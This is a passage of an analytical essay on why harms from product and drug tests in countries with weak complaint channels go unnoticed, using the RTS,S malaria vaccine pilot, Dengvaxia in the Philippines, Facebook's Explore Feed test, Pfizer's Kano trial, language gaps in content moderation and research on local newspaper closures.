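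The meningitis result excludes the fourfold or fivefold increase the evaluators were looking for, but not a much smaller one. With the coverage assumed earlier, a ratio of 1.79 between areas would mean that a vaccinated child's risk was about 2.4 times as high. To lower the upper limit to 1.2 with an estimate of 1, the researchers would need about 33 times as many cases, which would take more than 60 years to collect at the rate these hospitals found them.

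Small differences in the analysis also changed the estimate. In 2021, WHO had estimated a meningitis ratio of 0.81 (0.43 to 1.55) from nearly the same cases.

The results do not rule out the trial's signal for cerebral malaria. The estimated ratio is 1.03, but its interval includes the expected ratio of 1.6, as Asante and colleagues acknowledge. When the WHO's advisers reviewed the evidence in 2021, the upper limit for a similar definition was 1.52, just below 1.6. Even then, they considered this result less certain than the other two and supported further monitoring.

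#### Could these hospitals have found a harm?

The pilot gave some evidence that its hospitals and comparison areas could detect a real change in a common illness. Among children old enough for three doses, hospital admissions for severe malaria were 32% lower in the vaccinating areas (95% interval 5% to 51%). This was about what the researchers expected from the trial and the number of children vaccinated.

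The researchers also looked at admissions that a malaria vaccine should not affect. These were almost equally common in both sets of areas, with a ratio of 1.04 (0.93 to 1.17). A large difference would have suggested that one set of hospitals was admitting more children overall.

In October 2021 the WHO recommended the vaccine for children across sub-Saharan Africa and other regions with moderate or high malaria transmission. The benefit counted heavily in this decision because severe malaria, which includes cerebral malaria, had fallen overall. The same uncertainty about harm would be harder to accept in a product that only saves people time. Gavi's *RTS,S vaccine pilot* reports later data showing that deaths from all causes fell by 13% among children of vaccine age.

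### Six conditions for starting

The pilot also had conditions for its launch. In June 2017 the WHO's vaccine safety committee endorsed six signs that a country was ready to monitor the vaccine. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi agreed to have them in place six months before the first dose:

- at least 10 adverse-event reports per 100,000 surviving infants;
- a working expert committee that meets regularly to review such events;
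- trained investigation teams with enough resources;
- a tested plan for communicating about safety;
- a named person in the vaccination programme to oversee reporting and training;
- an active search for certain listed conditions, with data collection already under way.

Ashie and colleagues don't say which countries had met all six by the deadline, but they describe several failures after the launch. Malawi never set up a separate system to search for the listed conditions, mainly because it lacked money in the early years. Its expert committee stopped work for a long period and built up a backlog. In mid-2021, three months before the WHO made its recommendation, Malawi had still not finished assessing its serious events, and Kenya's reporting rate was below the minimum.

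Ghana did better on several counts. Its safety committee met eight times between June 2019 and August 2020, according to Ghana FDA's *Update No 4 on the Safety Monitoring of the Malaria Vaccine*. Staff in all districts of the pilot regions were supposed to check hospital records every week for the listed conditions. But staff in some districts without the vaccine thought they were exempt and reported few cases, which would have ruined any comparison with districts that had it. Regular reminders to regional staff made little difference.

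The minimum reporting rate, 10 reports per 100,000 infants, is also very low. In the texting trial near Harare, staff confirmed 44 adverse events among about 2,280 people, or roughly 1,900 per 100,000. A country could miss more than 99% of events like these and still meet the minimum. The comparison is rough because the trial included adults, but meeting the minimum is little evidence that a system would catch a rare harm.

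These conditions would have been more useful if the rollout had stopped when they were not met. The pilot could continue without a working committee in Malawi because the sentinel hospitals and village reporters did not depend on it. A company that launches with only a complaint form and a promise to review complaints has no backup when the review stops.

### What it costs to look

Schellenberg and colleagues describe the hospital and village surveillance as needing its own substantial staff and funding for several years. They give no cost estimate, but ten visits to each of 45,000 children would come to 450,000 home visits for GSK's study alone. *Enhancing Disease Surveillance and Pharmacovigilance Practices for RTS,S/AS01E Malaria Vaccine Rollout* (Haine and colleagues, 2026) describes training for about 5,000 community health workers and 1,000 study staff. Medical workers' average test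 scores rose from 41% to 72% after the first course, but the staff found the digital tools burdensome and made little use of them.

Staged introductions can also harm people in the comparison areas, who wait for something that may help them. Among children old enough for three doses, deaths from causes other than injury were 9% lower in the vaccinating areas (95% interval 0% to 18%). If the vaccine would have prevented 9% of the 1,631 such deaths in the comparison areas, about 150 children died because their area got it later. Across the interval, that number ranges from almost none to about 290. Nobody knew this in advance, and the trial's signals were a serious reason to wait, but the estimate shows why the evaluators planned to decide as soon as they had enough cases.

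#### False alarms from looking hard

The more harms a study tests for, the more likely it is to find one that isn't real. GSK's study tracked 15 conditions of special interest, from seizures to kidney failure, along with meningitis, malaria and deaths. For a harmless vaccine, a 95% interval lies entirely above 1 about once in 40 comparisons. If all 15 conditions were common enough to test and occurred independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 32%. Haine and colleagues did not adjust their analysis for the number of comparisons. The trial's three signals may also have been false alarms of this sort, found because researchers followed every child so carefully.

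Checking the data repeatedly adds to the risk of a false alarm, because each check is another chance for a random cluster to look like harm. GSK's researchers planned for this when they monitored meningitis. Each month, if new cases had appeared among vaccinated children, they would calculate how much better a raised risk explained the total number of cases than the pre-launch rate did. If the result passed a critical value set in advance, they would compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children and then investigate further, without immediately stopping the vaccine.

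Active surveillance also produces alarming figures. The regulators classed every report from Kenya's sentinel hospitals as serious because the children were in hospital. As a result, 92% of Kenya's reports counted as serious, compared with 20% of Ghana's. This difference could make the same vaccine look much more dangerous in Kenya.

### A dengue vaccine that harmed a hidden group

WHO's *Global Advisory Committee on Vaccine Safety, 6–7 June 2018* (2018) records discussions of both the coming malaria vaccine pilot and Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine that the Philippines had given to schoolchildren in selected regions. In November 2017 its maker, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that people who had never had dengue should not take it. The government halted the programme the next month. By then more than 830,000 schoolchildren had received the vaccine, according to Scientific American's *How the World’s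 First Dengue Vaccination Drive Ended in Disaster*.

The warning came from the manufacturer's reanalysis of its clinical trials, not from reports by Filipino parents or doctors. According to WHO's *Safety of dengue vaccine in the Philippines* (2018), the reanalysis used a blood test to separate participants who had previously had dengue from those who had not. Vaccinated participants had a lower risk of severe dengue and hospitalization overall, but those who had never been infected had a higher risk.

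Routine reports could hardly have revealed this, because a vaccinated child with severe dengue looks like a child the vaccine failed to protect. Doctors with doubts also had a reason to keep quiet. According to Scientific American, Garin, the health official who defended the programme, warned that medical practitioners who spread "misinformation" about Dengvaxia would be responsible for every dengue death the vaccine could have prevented.

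Even a comparison with randomly chosen areas might have missed the harm. Suppose 8,500 of 10,000 children have already had dengue, and the vaccine cuts severe cases among them from 80 to 40. Among the other 1,500, it doubles severe cases from 6 to 12. The total falls from 86 to 52, so the vaccinating areas have about 40% fewer severe cases, even though the vaccine has caused six more among children who had never had dengue.

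The RTS,S evaluators could check for harm to girls because every record gave the child's sex. Finding the harm from Dengvaxia required knowing which children had already had dengue, which a school's vaccination records would not show. A company that compared only average exam results between regions could similarly miss the harm from an AI tutor that helps most pupils but misleads those who speak a minority language.

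After Sanofi's announcement, a lack of reports was no longer the problem. The health department had counted 87 deaths among vaccinated children by May 2018 and 154 by September. Asian Journal's *DOH 19 out of 154 kids died of dengue despite Dengvaxia shot* reports that 19 of the 154 had dengue and the other 135 had illnesses such as heart disease, pneumonia and leukaemia.

A count like this means little unless we know how many deaths to expect. If 1 in 5,000 schoolchildren dies each year from any cause, a group of 830,000 would have 166 deaths a year without any vaccine. An independent panel of doctors at the Philippine General Hospital reviewed 14 of the deaths one by one, according to University of the Philippines Manila. Doctors can rule out the vaccine in this way when a child died of leukaemia, but when a vaccinated child died of dengue, they usually could not tell whether the vaccine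 made the illness worse or merely failed to prevent it.

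## How harm in test countries came to light

The malaria vaccine's evaluators chose which harms to look for before any child received a dose. An organization without such a plan depends on outsiders to notice a harm and publicise it. A Slovak journalist did so within days when Facebook tested a new design in six countries, but outsiders took more than four years to publicise the harm from Pfizer's test of an antibiotic on Nigerian children.

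### Facebook moves the news to a second feed

Facebook's main screen, the News Feed, normally mixes posts from a user's friends with posts from "pages", which belong to newspapers, shops, charities and political parties. On 19 October 2017 Facebook began to separate the two in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka, according to Global Voices' *Facebook's ‘Explore Feed’ Experiment Is Hurting Small Businesses, NGOs, and Political Groups*. The main feed there showed only friends' posts and paid content, and people had to open a second feed, called Explore, to see unpaid posts from the pages they followed. In other countries Explore was optional, and posts from pages stayed in the main feed.

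In a statement that appears in full in The Next Web's *Facebook’s reach-killing test in Slovakia is a big warning to all media* (2017), Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said the goal of the test was to learn whether people preferred separate places for personal and public content. He added that Facebook had no current plan to extend the test beyond the six countries. Terenzani (2017) reported in *Slovak publishers now know better than to panic about Facebook Explore* that social media experts still expected it to spread if users liked it.

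Filip Struhárik, social media editor at the Slovak newspaper Denník N, described the effects in English on 21 October. The organic reach of several major Slovak news sites (the number of people who saw their posts without paid promotion) had dropped by two-thirds. Foreign technology sites picked up the story, and by 23 October, four days after the test began, Mosseri had responded with his statement.

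#### Most users did not notice

Publishers noticed the drop quickly because they watch their visitor numbers every day, but some needed help to find the cause. In *Hey, Mark Zuckerberg*, a *New York Times* opinion piece, Stevan Dojcinovic (2017), who edits a non-profit investigative newsroom in Serbia, recalls that he first took the drop for a glitch. The head of Khmerload, a Cambodian site that publishes viral stories, learned from press coverage that the test had reached Cambodia, according to Nieman Lab's *When a Facebook test moves news stories to a separate feed* (2017).

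Khmerload also surveyed a small number of its users, and most seemed unaware that its posts had left their main feed. A product manager at the Slovak daily Sme told Terenzani that an average user would not have noticed the change if the media had not reported it. The manager's mother had noticed only posts from pages she did not follow. Those posts were advertisements. Tharum Bun, a Cambodian social media analyst whom Global Voices quotes, thought an hour without Facebook would have angered people much more.

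Readers can't notice that a news story is missing unless they know it exists. Even if all of Cambodia's almost five million Facebook users had had a complaint button on their phones, they would probably have reported very little about missing news.

#### Which countries complained first

The table shows when complaints from five of the countries had appeared in English. Publishers may have complained earlier in their own languages.

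| Country | Losses that page owners reported | Complaints public by |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | Several major news sites reached two-thirds fewer people | 21 October 2017 |
| Guatemala | Traffic to the news site Soy502 fell 66% | 23 October 2017 |
| Cambodia | Khmerload's posts reached half as many people | 23 October 2017 |
| Serbia | The whistleblowing site Pistaljka reached 85% fewer people | 15 November 2017 |
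| Sri Lanka | Publishers lost visitors (no figures) | 3 March 2018 |

Slovakia ranked 17th in the 2017 World Press Freedom Index, the best position in Central Europe (RTVS, *Press freedom in Slovakia not ideal, but best within Central Europe*), and Serbia ranked 66th of 180 countries (SafeJournalists, *2017 World Press Freedom Index*). Slovakia complained first, but press freedom does not explain the rest of the order. Cambodia's ruling party faced accusations of silencing the opposition and independent media before an election, but complaints from Cambodia appeared on Twitter within four days. Criticising an American company was probably much safer there than criticising the government.

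Contacts abroad seem to have mattered too. The Sri Lankan complaint comes from *Did Facebook’s “Explore” experiment increase our exposure to fake news?* (Gunawardene, 2018), which says that both large media houses and bloggers there had suffered. An international news agency had to ask for this comment, just as vaccinated people in Zimbabwe had to be asked by text message.

Nieman Lab quoted publishers in Guatemala and Cambodia but nobody from Sri Lanka or Bolivia. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), the press-freedom group that compiles the index, protested against the test in November and also quoted nobody from those two countries. Facebook had made the same change in all six countries, so Bolivian publishers very probably lost readers too. Someone who judged the test by international news coverage might have thought it had done no harm in Bolivia.

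#### How much publishers lost

Many of the alarming first figures measured reach, which a newspaper can lose without losing many readers. Pixel Envy's *On the Receiving End of Being De-Prioritized in Facebook’s News Feed* reports that Denník N had long received about 40% of its readers from Facebook. It also gives Struhárik's later figures, which show readership down by 3% on the previous year in November and by nearly 6% in December, when less than 30% came from Facebook. If Facebook had supplied 40 of every 100 readers a year earlier, it supplied no more than about 28 of the 94 who remained in December, so other sources must have made up about half of the loss from Facebook.

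Smaller sites did worse. Struhárik wrote that some had lost tens of percentage points of their traffic. The Guatemalan site Soy502 normally got 60% to 70% of its traffic from Facebook, so a 66% fall means almost all of those visitors disappeared.

Some of the early figures can't be entirely due to the test. Traffic to Nómada, a Guatemalan magazine, fell by 57% compared with a six-day average from September. Facebook normally supplied just under half of its traffic, so even losing every visitor from Facebook would not have caused such a fall. Guatemala had been in political turmoil, and September may have been an unusually busy month for news.

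Plaza Pública, an investigative site in Guatemala, gave Nieman Lab figures on its new and returning visitors from Facebook. In a typical week before the change, about 32 of every 100 visits from Facebook were by new visitors and 68 by returning ones. After the change, the site got 52 visits for every 100 it had before, about 24 by new visitors and 28 by returning ones. New visits fell by about a quarter and returning visits by nearly 60%. One would expect this if followers had stopped seeing the site's posts while friends' shares still brought in some new visitors.

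In *Facebook News Feed Changes* (2018), the Media Development Investment Fund, which finances independent media, compared publishers in the test countries with others in nearby markets and found a steep fall in traffic in the test countries. This comparison is better evidence than any single publisher's complaint or a site's own past traffic, which is a poor guide when the news varies so much from week to week.

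#### Would a smaller test have shown the harm?

Khmerload's chief executive suggested that Facebook should test such changes on only some of the people in a country. This would have hurt publishers far less, but it would also have made the harm nearly invisible to them. If Facebook had moved page posts for one user in a hundred, a site that gets 65% of its visitors from Facebook would have lost at most 0.65% of its visitors, far too little to notice amid the normal variation in a week's traffic.

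In a test that split users into two groups, Facebook could have found the harm by comparing how much news each group opened. It would have had to think to check, because no journalist would have reported the problem. The whole-country test did more damage but gave outsiders a chance to notice it.

### What Facebook measured

Facebook told Soy502 about the test in advance, and a journalist there said the staff had known a drop in visitors was coming but were not prepared for its size. Facebook must therefore have expected publishers to lose visitors. RSF says the media in the six countries had no warning, so perhaps Facebook told only selected partners.

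Facebook also recorded how many people saw each post. But according to Nieman Lab, the company was evaluating whether users shared and commented more and whether they said they preferred the new arrangement. These measures of user satisfaction could not show whether Cambodians were less well informed before an election or whether a small newspaper was about to close.

Facebook ended the test on 1 March 2018, 133 days after it began. In *Ending the Explore Feed Test*, Mosseri (2018) wrote that the main reason was users' dissatisfaction. In surveys, people were less satisfied with the posts they saw, and the second feed had not helped them connect with friends and family. Mosseri also acknowledged feedback that the test had made it harder for people to reach important information and that Facebook had not explained the test clearly. He wrote that Facebook would change how it decided where to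 test products, but he did not say how.

The surveys are an example of active surveillance, and they worked for the question Facebook asked. But if people had enjoyed the new feed, the same surveys would have supported keeping it, and publishers would have lost just as many readers. We can't tell how much the complaints contributed to the decision. Facebook said in October that the test would last a few months, and it did, so there is no sign that four months of protest shortened it.

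The protest also did not stop Facebook from showing people less news. Early in 2018 the company changed the News Feed worldwide to favour posts from friends and family. Mosseri presented this as a better way than the test to give people more of those posts, and said that it meant less public content from businesses, brands and media. The change was milder than the test because it left page posts in the main feed, but the harm that publishers had complained about was still part of its design. MDIF used the experience of the six countries to help publishers elsewhere prepare for a loss of traffic.

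#### People who are good at complaining

Few groups were better placed to complain than publishers, who had daily figures, a clear date on which the figures fell, and newspapers to print their objections in. The Serbian daily *Danas* sent Facebook an open letter, and Dojcinovic wrote in the *New York Times*. Even so, he wrote that Serbians could hold the company accountable only by calling it out publicly.

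The same change hurt small shops and charities in Cambodia, where pages lost up to 60% of their visitors and interactions, according to Global Voices. Small charities could not pay to return to the main feed, as large international ones could. Most people heard of these losses only because journalists were already writing about the test. If Facebook had moved posts from shops but not from news outlets, outsiders might have taken much longer to notice.

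#### When the product carries the complaints

The test also weakened a complaint channel, because the newsrooms that would ordinarily expose a harmful product lost readers. In *Facebook's "Explore Feed" Experiment Threatens Independent Voices in Serbia*, Šajkaš explains that nearly all of the country's independent media had moved to the web because the government dominated television and the press. About 3.5 million of Serbia's 7 million people used Facebook, and for many young people it was often the only source of information.

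If a news story about a faulty loan app would normally prompt 30 victims to come forward, it might prompt only 10 when it reaches a third as many people. A company testing the app in Serbia that autumn would therefore have received fewer complaints for reasons unrelated to the app. A chatbot that people consult instead of reading a newspaper could have a similar effect.

Gunawardene also suggests that hiding reputable news may have left Sri Lankans more exposed to false stories from their friends, but offers no measurements. Pixel Envy suggests that the effect could go either way, because casual readers might see fewer misleading links while keener readers might see less beyond what they already followed. Finding out would have required recording what a sample of Sri Lankans saw before and during the test. Without such a record, publishers' complaints could show that they had lost visitors,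 but not how the test had affected everyone else.

### Pfizer's antibiotic trial in Kano

In April 1996 a meningitis epidemic was killing people in Kano, a city in northern Nigeria. The charity Doctors Without Borders was treating patients there with approved antibiotics. Researchers from the American drug company Pfizer set up a second centre at the same site to test trovafloxacin, or Trovan, an antibiotic that the United States had not yet approved. According to *Pfizer settles with victims of Nigerian drug trial* (Lenzer, 2011), about 200 children took part. Half received Trovan and half received ceftriaxone, an existing antibiotic.

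This was a clinical trial, not the first stage of a launch, but Pfizer was also testing a product far from its main market, on people with little power to object. Eleven of the children died, and others were left with disabilities such as deafness and paralysis, according to Democracy Now!'s *WikiLeaks Cables Pfizer Targeted Nigerian Attorney* (2010). The researchers had not obtained signed consent forms, and medical staff said Pfizer had not told parents the drug was experimental.

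The public learned of this in December 2000, when the *Washington Post* began a series of six articles on drug trials abroad. The first, *Where Profits and Lives Hang in Balance*, opens with a ten-year-old girl who weighed 41 pounds (about 19 kilograms) and died in the trial. Her death was recorded and reported to the United States under patient number 6587-0069, but it took four years and eight months for anyone outside to learn how the trial had been run.

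#### Why nobody complained sooner

Parents who did not know about the experiment could not complain about it. If their child died, they would blame the meningitis, just as parents of a feverish child blame malaria rather than the pills. The staff knew more but had reasons to keep quiet. One Nigerian doctor told the *Post* that he had thought the experiment was bad but had not objected because the government, then under military rule, seemed to back it.

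Official channels were not much better. A Nigerian government panel investigated and concluded that Pfizer had never obtained authorization to give the children the drug. Deseret News' *Panel faults Pfizer in 1996 Nigerian drug trial* reports that the panel's findings stayed unpublished for five years, although journalists and the children's lawyers asked for them. The *Post* eventually got a copy from a source who requested anonymity out of fear for their safety.

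The courts acted only after the press had reported on the trial. Doctors Without Borders' *Pfizer Falsely Claims MSF Involvement in the Company's Unethical 1996 Drug Trials* says the *Post*'s article triggered the legal proceedings. Nigerian officials brought criminal and civil charges in 2007. In August 2011, fifteen years after the trial, Lenzer reported that Pfizer had paid $175,000 to each of four families whose children had died. The families involved strongly criticised the settlement.

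#### Pfizer's defence

Pfizer has consistently denied wrongdoing. In a statement quoted by The Washington Post (2001), it said the Nigerian federal and state governments had approved the study and the families had consented. In 2006 Pfizer said it had acted with the government's full knowledge and that Trovan had "unquestionably saved lives". It also said all the scientific information available at the time had pointed to a drug with great potential, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Pfizer responds to Washington Post article on Trovan trials in Nigeria*.

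The evidence on ethics approval counts against the company. According to a letter dated six days before the trial, the hospital's ethics committee had approved it. But the hospital had no such committee then, and Abdulhamid Isa Dutse, the doctor who presided over the tests, said the letter was written up to a year after they ended. Criminal Legal News' *PLN editor quoted in article about medical experimentation* gives both details, citing the *Post*.

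Pfizer's case is stronger on the deaths. Five children died on Trovan and six on ceftriaxone, according to Zenopa's *Pfizer denies Nigerian trial wrongdoing* (2006), so the trial gives no reason to think that Trovan killed more children than the older drug. But the trial was too small to rule this out. With about 100 children in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio of death rates runs from roughly 0.26 to 2.6. The similar death counts also weaken the claim that Trovan saved lives that would otherwise have been lost. Many of the children would surely have died without any antibiotic, but an approved one was available at the same site.

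Some children on Trovan also developed arthritis. Zenopa says there is no suggestion that Trovan caused it, because six children died on the other drug. But those deaths don't show whether Trovan caused arthritis. To find out, doctors would have to count joint problems in both groups and follow the children long enough to detect them.

Pfizer's own monitoring could have caught a large excess of deaths because the trial had a comparison group, but it could not have caught a failure to ask for consent, which doesn't show in a child's results. A visitor who asked to see the signed consent forms and the ethics committee's minutes could have found the problem in an afternoon. Many other wrongs in a product test, such as collecting data without permission, also don't show up in the outcomes a company tracks, and the people affected may never know about them.

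### Myanmar and the harms a company already knew about

Facebook expanded quickly in Myanmar, but not as a test. The journalist Mathew Ingram describes how cheap smartphones and one-dollar SIM cards became widely available after the telephone industry opened up, and how almost all of the phones came with Facebook installed. Paul Mozur, a *New York Times* reporter, told Ingram that Facebook had replaced newspapers and the campaigns through which charities and other agencies reached people in remote areas. Wirathu, who led a movement against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, had once spread his message in printed pamphlets, but he reached far more people by posting fake images on Facebook.

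Quartz's *Facebook's power to undermine democracy is getting stronger* contrasts Myanmar with Cambodia, where the problem came directly from Facebook's experiment. Publishers in Cambodia saw their figures drop on a particular day, and Facebook could undo the change. Hatred in Myanmar spread along with ordinary use of the product, so there was no such drop to notice and no single feature to switch off.

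The measures that Facebook used for the Explore test would have been misleading here, because someone who agrees with a hateful post may well share it, comment on it and report being satisfied. The people in danger are the post's targets, who may not use Facebook at all. Even if one of them complains, the complaint helps only if someone at the company can read it. A survey that covers only users would miss many of the victims, however well designed.

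A company may also know of a harm and decide not to act. Sophie Zhang, a Facebook employee who later became a whistleblower, dealt with campaigns that used fake accounts to manipulate politics. In Brazil's 2018 election, for instance, millions of fake reactions and fans supported major politicians of all persuasions. In a memo quoted in CEPR's *Election Interference in Latin America a Growing Danger*, Zhang wrote that Facebook concentrated its enforcement on places such as the United States and Western Europe, where such campaigns were most likely to cause it public trouble. She wrote that when staff spotted campaigns in smaller countries with less Western news coverage, the company "simply didn't care enough to stop them".

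This is one employee's account, and a company with limited staff has to put some countries first. But if Zhang is right, Facebook ranked countries partly by how much publicity the harm would attract, which is harder to defend than ranking them by how much people were suffering. In that case, weak complaint channels make the company less likely to learn of a harm and also give it less reason to act when it does. Better monitoring would solve only the first problem.

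### Harms that leave no case history

Case histories include only harms that somebody eventually made public, so they are a poor guide to how often harm stays hidden. Suppose that companies run 100 harmful tests, 50 in countries with strong complaint channels, where a harm has an 80% chance of becoming public, and 50 in countries with weak channels, where the chance is 10%. We would expect 40 cases from the first group and 5 from the second to become public, and the other 55 to stay hidden. Nearly nine in ten of the published cases would come from the countries with strong channels, which could make those countries look like the more dangerous places to run a test.

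The delays in published cases are also misleading, because the harms that take longest to surface are the least likely to have surfaced yet. The Kano trial took four years and eight months to reach the newspapers. If a company ran a similar trial in mid-2022 and the news took as long to emerge, the public would first hear of it in early 2027. An average delay calculated from the cases known today would omit that trial.

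Case histories do not show how common harm is, either, because tests that hurt nobody rarely make the news. Mosseri wrote that Facebook constantly tried out new features, design changes and ranking updates. Few of these caused an international protest, and most were probably harmless. We can't tell from the histories how many of the rest did damage that no publisher or foreign reporter noticed.

These cases are still good evidence of how harm can escape notice. The Explore test shows that millions of people can lose something without realising it, and one such case is enough to refute the idea that users will always complain. Kano shows that the public can miss a wrong even when the company records every death.

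Leaked documents can reveal cases that ordinary complaints miss. The Nigerian panel's report and Zhang's memo both described matters that had stayed inside an organization. But a leak can happen only if someone inside knew of the harm, wrote it down and was willing to take a risk, so leaks don't reveal harm the organization never noticed.

A fairer sample would be drawn from a list of tests instead of a list of scandals. An auditor could take every regional test a company ran in one year, choose 30 at random, and send interviewers to ask users, bystanders and local businesses in each place what had changed. If serious harm turned up in 6 of the 30 and the press had reported only one of them, that would give a rough estimate of how much harm is missing from the public record. The auditor would need the complete list from the company, including tests it had quietly dropped.

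## Measured effects of language, press coverage and legal recourse

The histories of Facebook's news feed test and Pfizer's trial can't show how much each weakness in a complaint channel matters, because a country with a timid press often also has slow courts and a language that foreign companies don't read. Researchers have learned more by comparing places within one country, or languages under one law, so that fewer things differ at once. Some of their studies measure whether anyone finds out about a harm, and others measure whether companies do more harm when fewer people are watching. If companies do, a market with few complaints may also be more dangerous.

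### Report forms that users couldn't read

The most detailed evidence on language comes from a large set of internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. News organizations published extracts.

A memo from December 2020 warned that Afghans could not easily report hateful posts. Facebook had not translated its rules into Pashto or Dari, the country's two official languages, and its reporting forms contained many English words, according to *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*. A month later, an internal research note said that only a few categories of abuse had been translated into Pashto and that the translation of "hate speech" did not seem accurate, as KVIA, a Texas television station, reported. Facebook offered its service in more than 110 languages at the time but had reviewers for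 about 70.

Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes an internal study that put Facebook's "action rate" for hate speech in Afghanistan at 0.23%, or about 2 posts in every 1,000. Another internal document estimated that the company's impact on hate speech was about 3% in many combinations of language and country. If the two figures are comparable, Facebook did about 13 times worse in Afghanistan, but it missed nearly all the hate speech in the other places too. Better Pashto forms could therefore have solved at most the smaller part of the problem.

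The 0.23% also results from several failures. Some users must have given up on the form, and some reports may never have reached anyone who could read them. The Independent reported that Facebook lacked a list of Afghan slurs to search for.

Facebook also looks for hate speech with classifiers, programs that scan posts whether or not anyone has complained. This kind of active surveillance is most useful where people can't report easily. But in 2020 Facebook had no hate speech classifiers for Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's main languages, according to TechCentral. At the end of 2021, users in Ethiopia were also less likely than users anywhere else on the platform to finish a report they had started, according to Digital Watch's *The consequences of Meta's multilingual content moderation strategies*. JURIST's *African newspaper 'The Continent' reports Facebook failed to contain hate speech*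 (2021) quotes a Facebook team that admitted it was "blind to the extent of the problem".

Facebook's parent company, Meta, replied in *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (2021) that it could now review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, had software to find hate speech in the first two, and had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of content in six months. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that Facebook still lacked hate speech classifiers in Ethiopia in late 2021. The leaked documents may describe an earlier period than Meta's statement. The 92,000 figure is hard to interpret without the total number of hateful posts. If Facebook caught 3% of them, there were about 3 million, and if it caught 0.23%, there were about 40 million.

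Haugen said that Facebook usually added a language to its moderation programme during a crisis, and that even a minimal system could take up to a year to build. A company that waits until trouble starts to build its reporting system would have almost no way to learn of harm during a three-month observation period.

These documents are unusually good evidence because the people who wrote them could see the company's data. But employees who want more staff for a neglected country have a reason to stress its problems, and journalists chose which extracts to publish. None of the documents compares similar users with and without a translated form, so they don't show how much translation alone would have increased reporting.

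### Who reads the reports

Translating a complaint form does little good if no staff can read the responses. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to report on their moderators' language skills at least every six months, according to the European Commission. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* used these reports to compare the number of moderators in each language with how much people post in it.

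On X (formerly Twitter), Portuguese had 9% as many moderators per post as English, and Arabic and Spanish had 7%, according to The Media Leader. X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although people post 78 times as much in Italian. Users who complain in Italian may therefore wait far longer than those who complain in Bulgarian, even though Italy is the larger and richer market.

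The number of moderators per post depends as much on the company as on the language. On YouTube, most languages with moderators had more of them per post than English did. Languages of the Global South had on average 55% of English's allocation on YouTube and 7.5% on X. The study also found platforms with menus in Greek, Czech and Romanian but no moderators for those languages.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that the human reviewers Twitter reported having could check about 25% of hateful tweets in German and 1% in Spanish. Reviewing 80% of hateful tweets across eight languages would cost about 16.6% of the company's annual revenue, while the UK's Online Safety Act caps fines at 10%, so a company might find it cheaper to pay the fine. If reviewers checked the most widely seen posts first, preventing 80% of exposure to hate would cost about 7.9%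 of revenue.

These modeled figures estimate how many posts the staff could review, not how many harms they missed. Moderators can also use machine translation, but it has drawbacks. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* reports an experiment in which English speakers who read translations of problematic Mandarin posts judged them differently from Mandarin speakers who read the originals.

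Staffing also changes fast. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, but none dedicated to Maltese or Irish (Kroet, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*, 2024). By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, or one for every 50,000 users (Shopifreaks, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). Software made 94.1% of TikTok's removals in that period without human review (Social Media Today), so the cut may have done little damage in languages where the software works well.

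Software tends to work worst in languages with little digital text to learn from. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts who build detection tools for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. They blamed scarce data, but also blamed technology companies for keeping user data to themselves and investing little in these languages.

#### Covered on paper

The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), an American digital rights group, studied the same four languages through interviews and a survey of 562 users. The survey can't measure how common each problem is in the whole population, but the project found problems that a count of moderators would miss. KICTANet's *Content Moderation of Kiswahili on Social Media Platforms* reports that TikTok's moderators for Kiswahili, which is spoken across East Africa, were mainly Kenyan, so they may not understand a Tanzanian insult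 or political joke. JamiiForums, a regional platform, instead hires native speakers from each country.

Thakur writes in *New CDT research report* that speakers of Maghrebi Arabic had so little faith in ordinary reports that they organised mass reporting of the same post. A platform could receive 500 reports about one post and take them as proof of an active complaint channel, when people sent so many because a single report did nothing. Mass reporting can also be a form of attack, as when groups that supported the Syrian president Bashar Assad flagged dissidents' posts to get them removed, according to The Independent.

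Reports sometimes have no effect even when the platform receives them. Human Rights Myanmar tracked 232 hateful posts on Facebook, and about half disappeared without the group reporting them. Most of the rest stayed online even after the group reported them and appealed. People who see this happen a few times will probably stop reporting.

### When a local newspaper closes

The best study of the press, *When the local newspaper leaves town* by Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, measures how companies' violations change after a local newspaper closes. It covers 10,647 facilities of publicly listed US companies, such as factories, shops and offices, between 2000 and 2017. During that time, 33 daily newspapers closed in counties that contained 1,357 of the facilities. The study compares the change in violations at these facilities, from the three years before a closure to the three years after,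 with the change at facilities elsewhere in the same state.

After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The gap between these percentages partly comes from the method. Most facilities have no violation in a given year, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every violation count and penalty amount before taking logarithms. When a facility goes from no violations to one and pays a typical penalty of $15,000, its violation figure rises from 1 to 2 and its penalty figure from 1 to 15,001.

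If most of the change came from facilities going from no violations to one, both results mean roughly 1.5 more violations a year for every 100 facilities, an increase of about 10% over the average of 16. The larger percentage would then be weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that the violations carried higher penalties on average.

#### Worse behaviour or better detection?

The study counts only violations that federal agencies detected and penalised, and this count rose after a newspaper closed. If newspapers only helped agencies find violations, the count should have fallen, so companies must have behaved worse, unless the agencies were looking harder. Heese and colleagues found no significant change in workplace safety inspections. They also found that toxic releases rose by 18.3% after a closure, in a smaller sample of 862 facilities. Companies report these releases to the environmental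 regulator themselves, so the figure doesn't depend on inspectors detecting them.

Official records probably understate how much violations rise after a newspaper closes. Suppose the companies in a county commit 100 violations a year and agencies detect 20. After the newspaper closes, violations rise to 130, but the agencies get fewer tips and detect only 17% of violations, or 22. Recorded violations rise by 10%, although actual violations rise by 30%.

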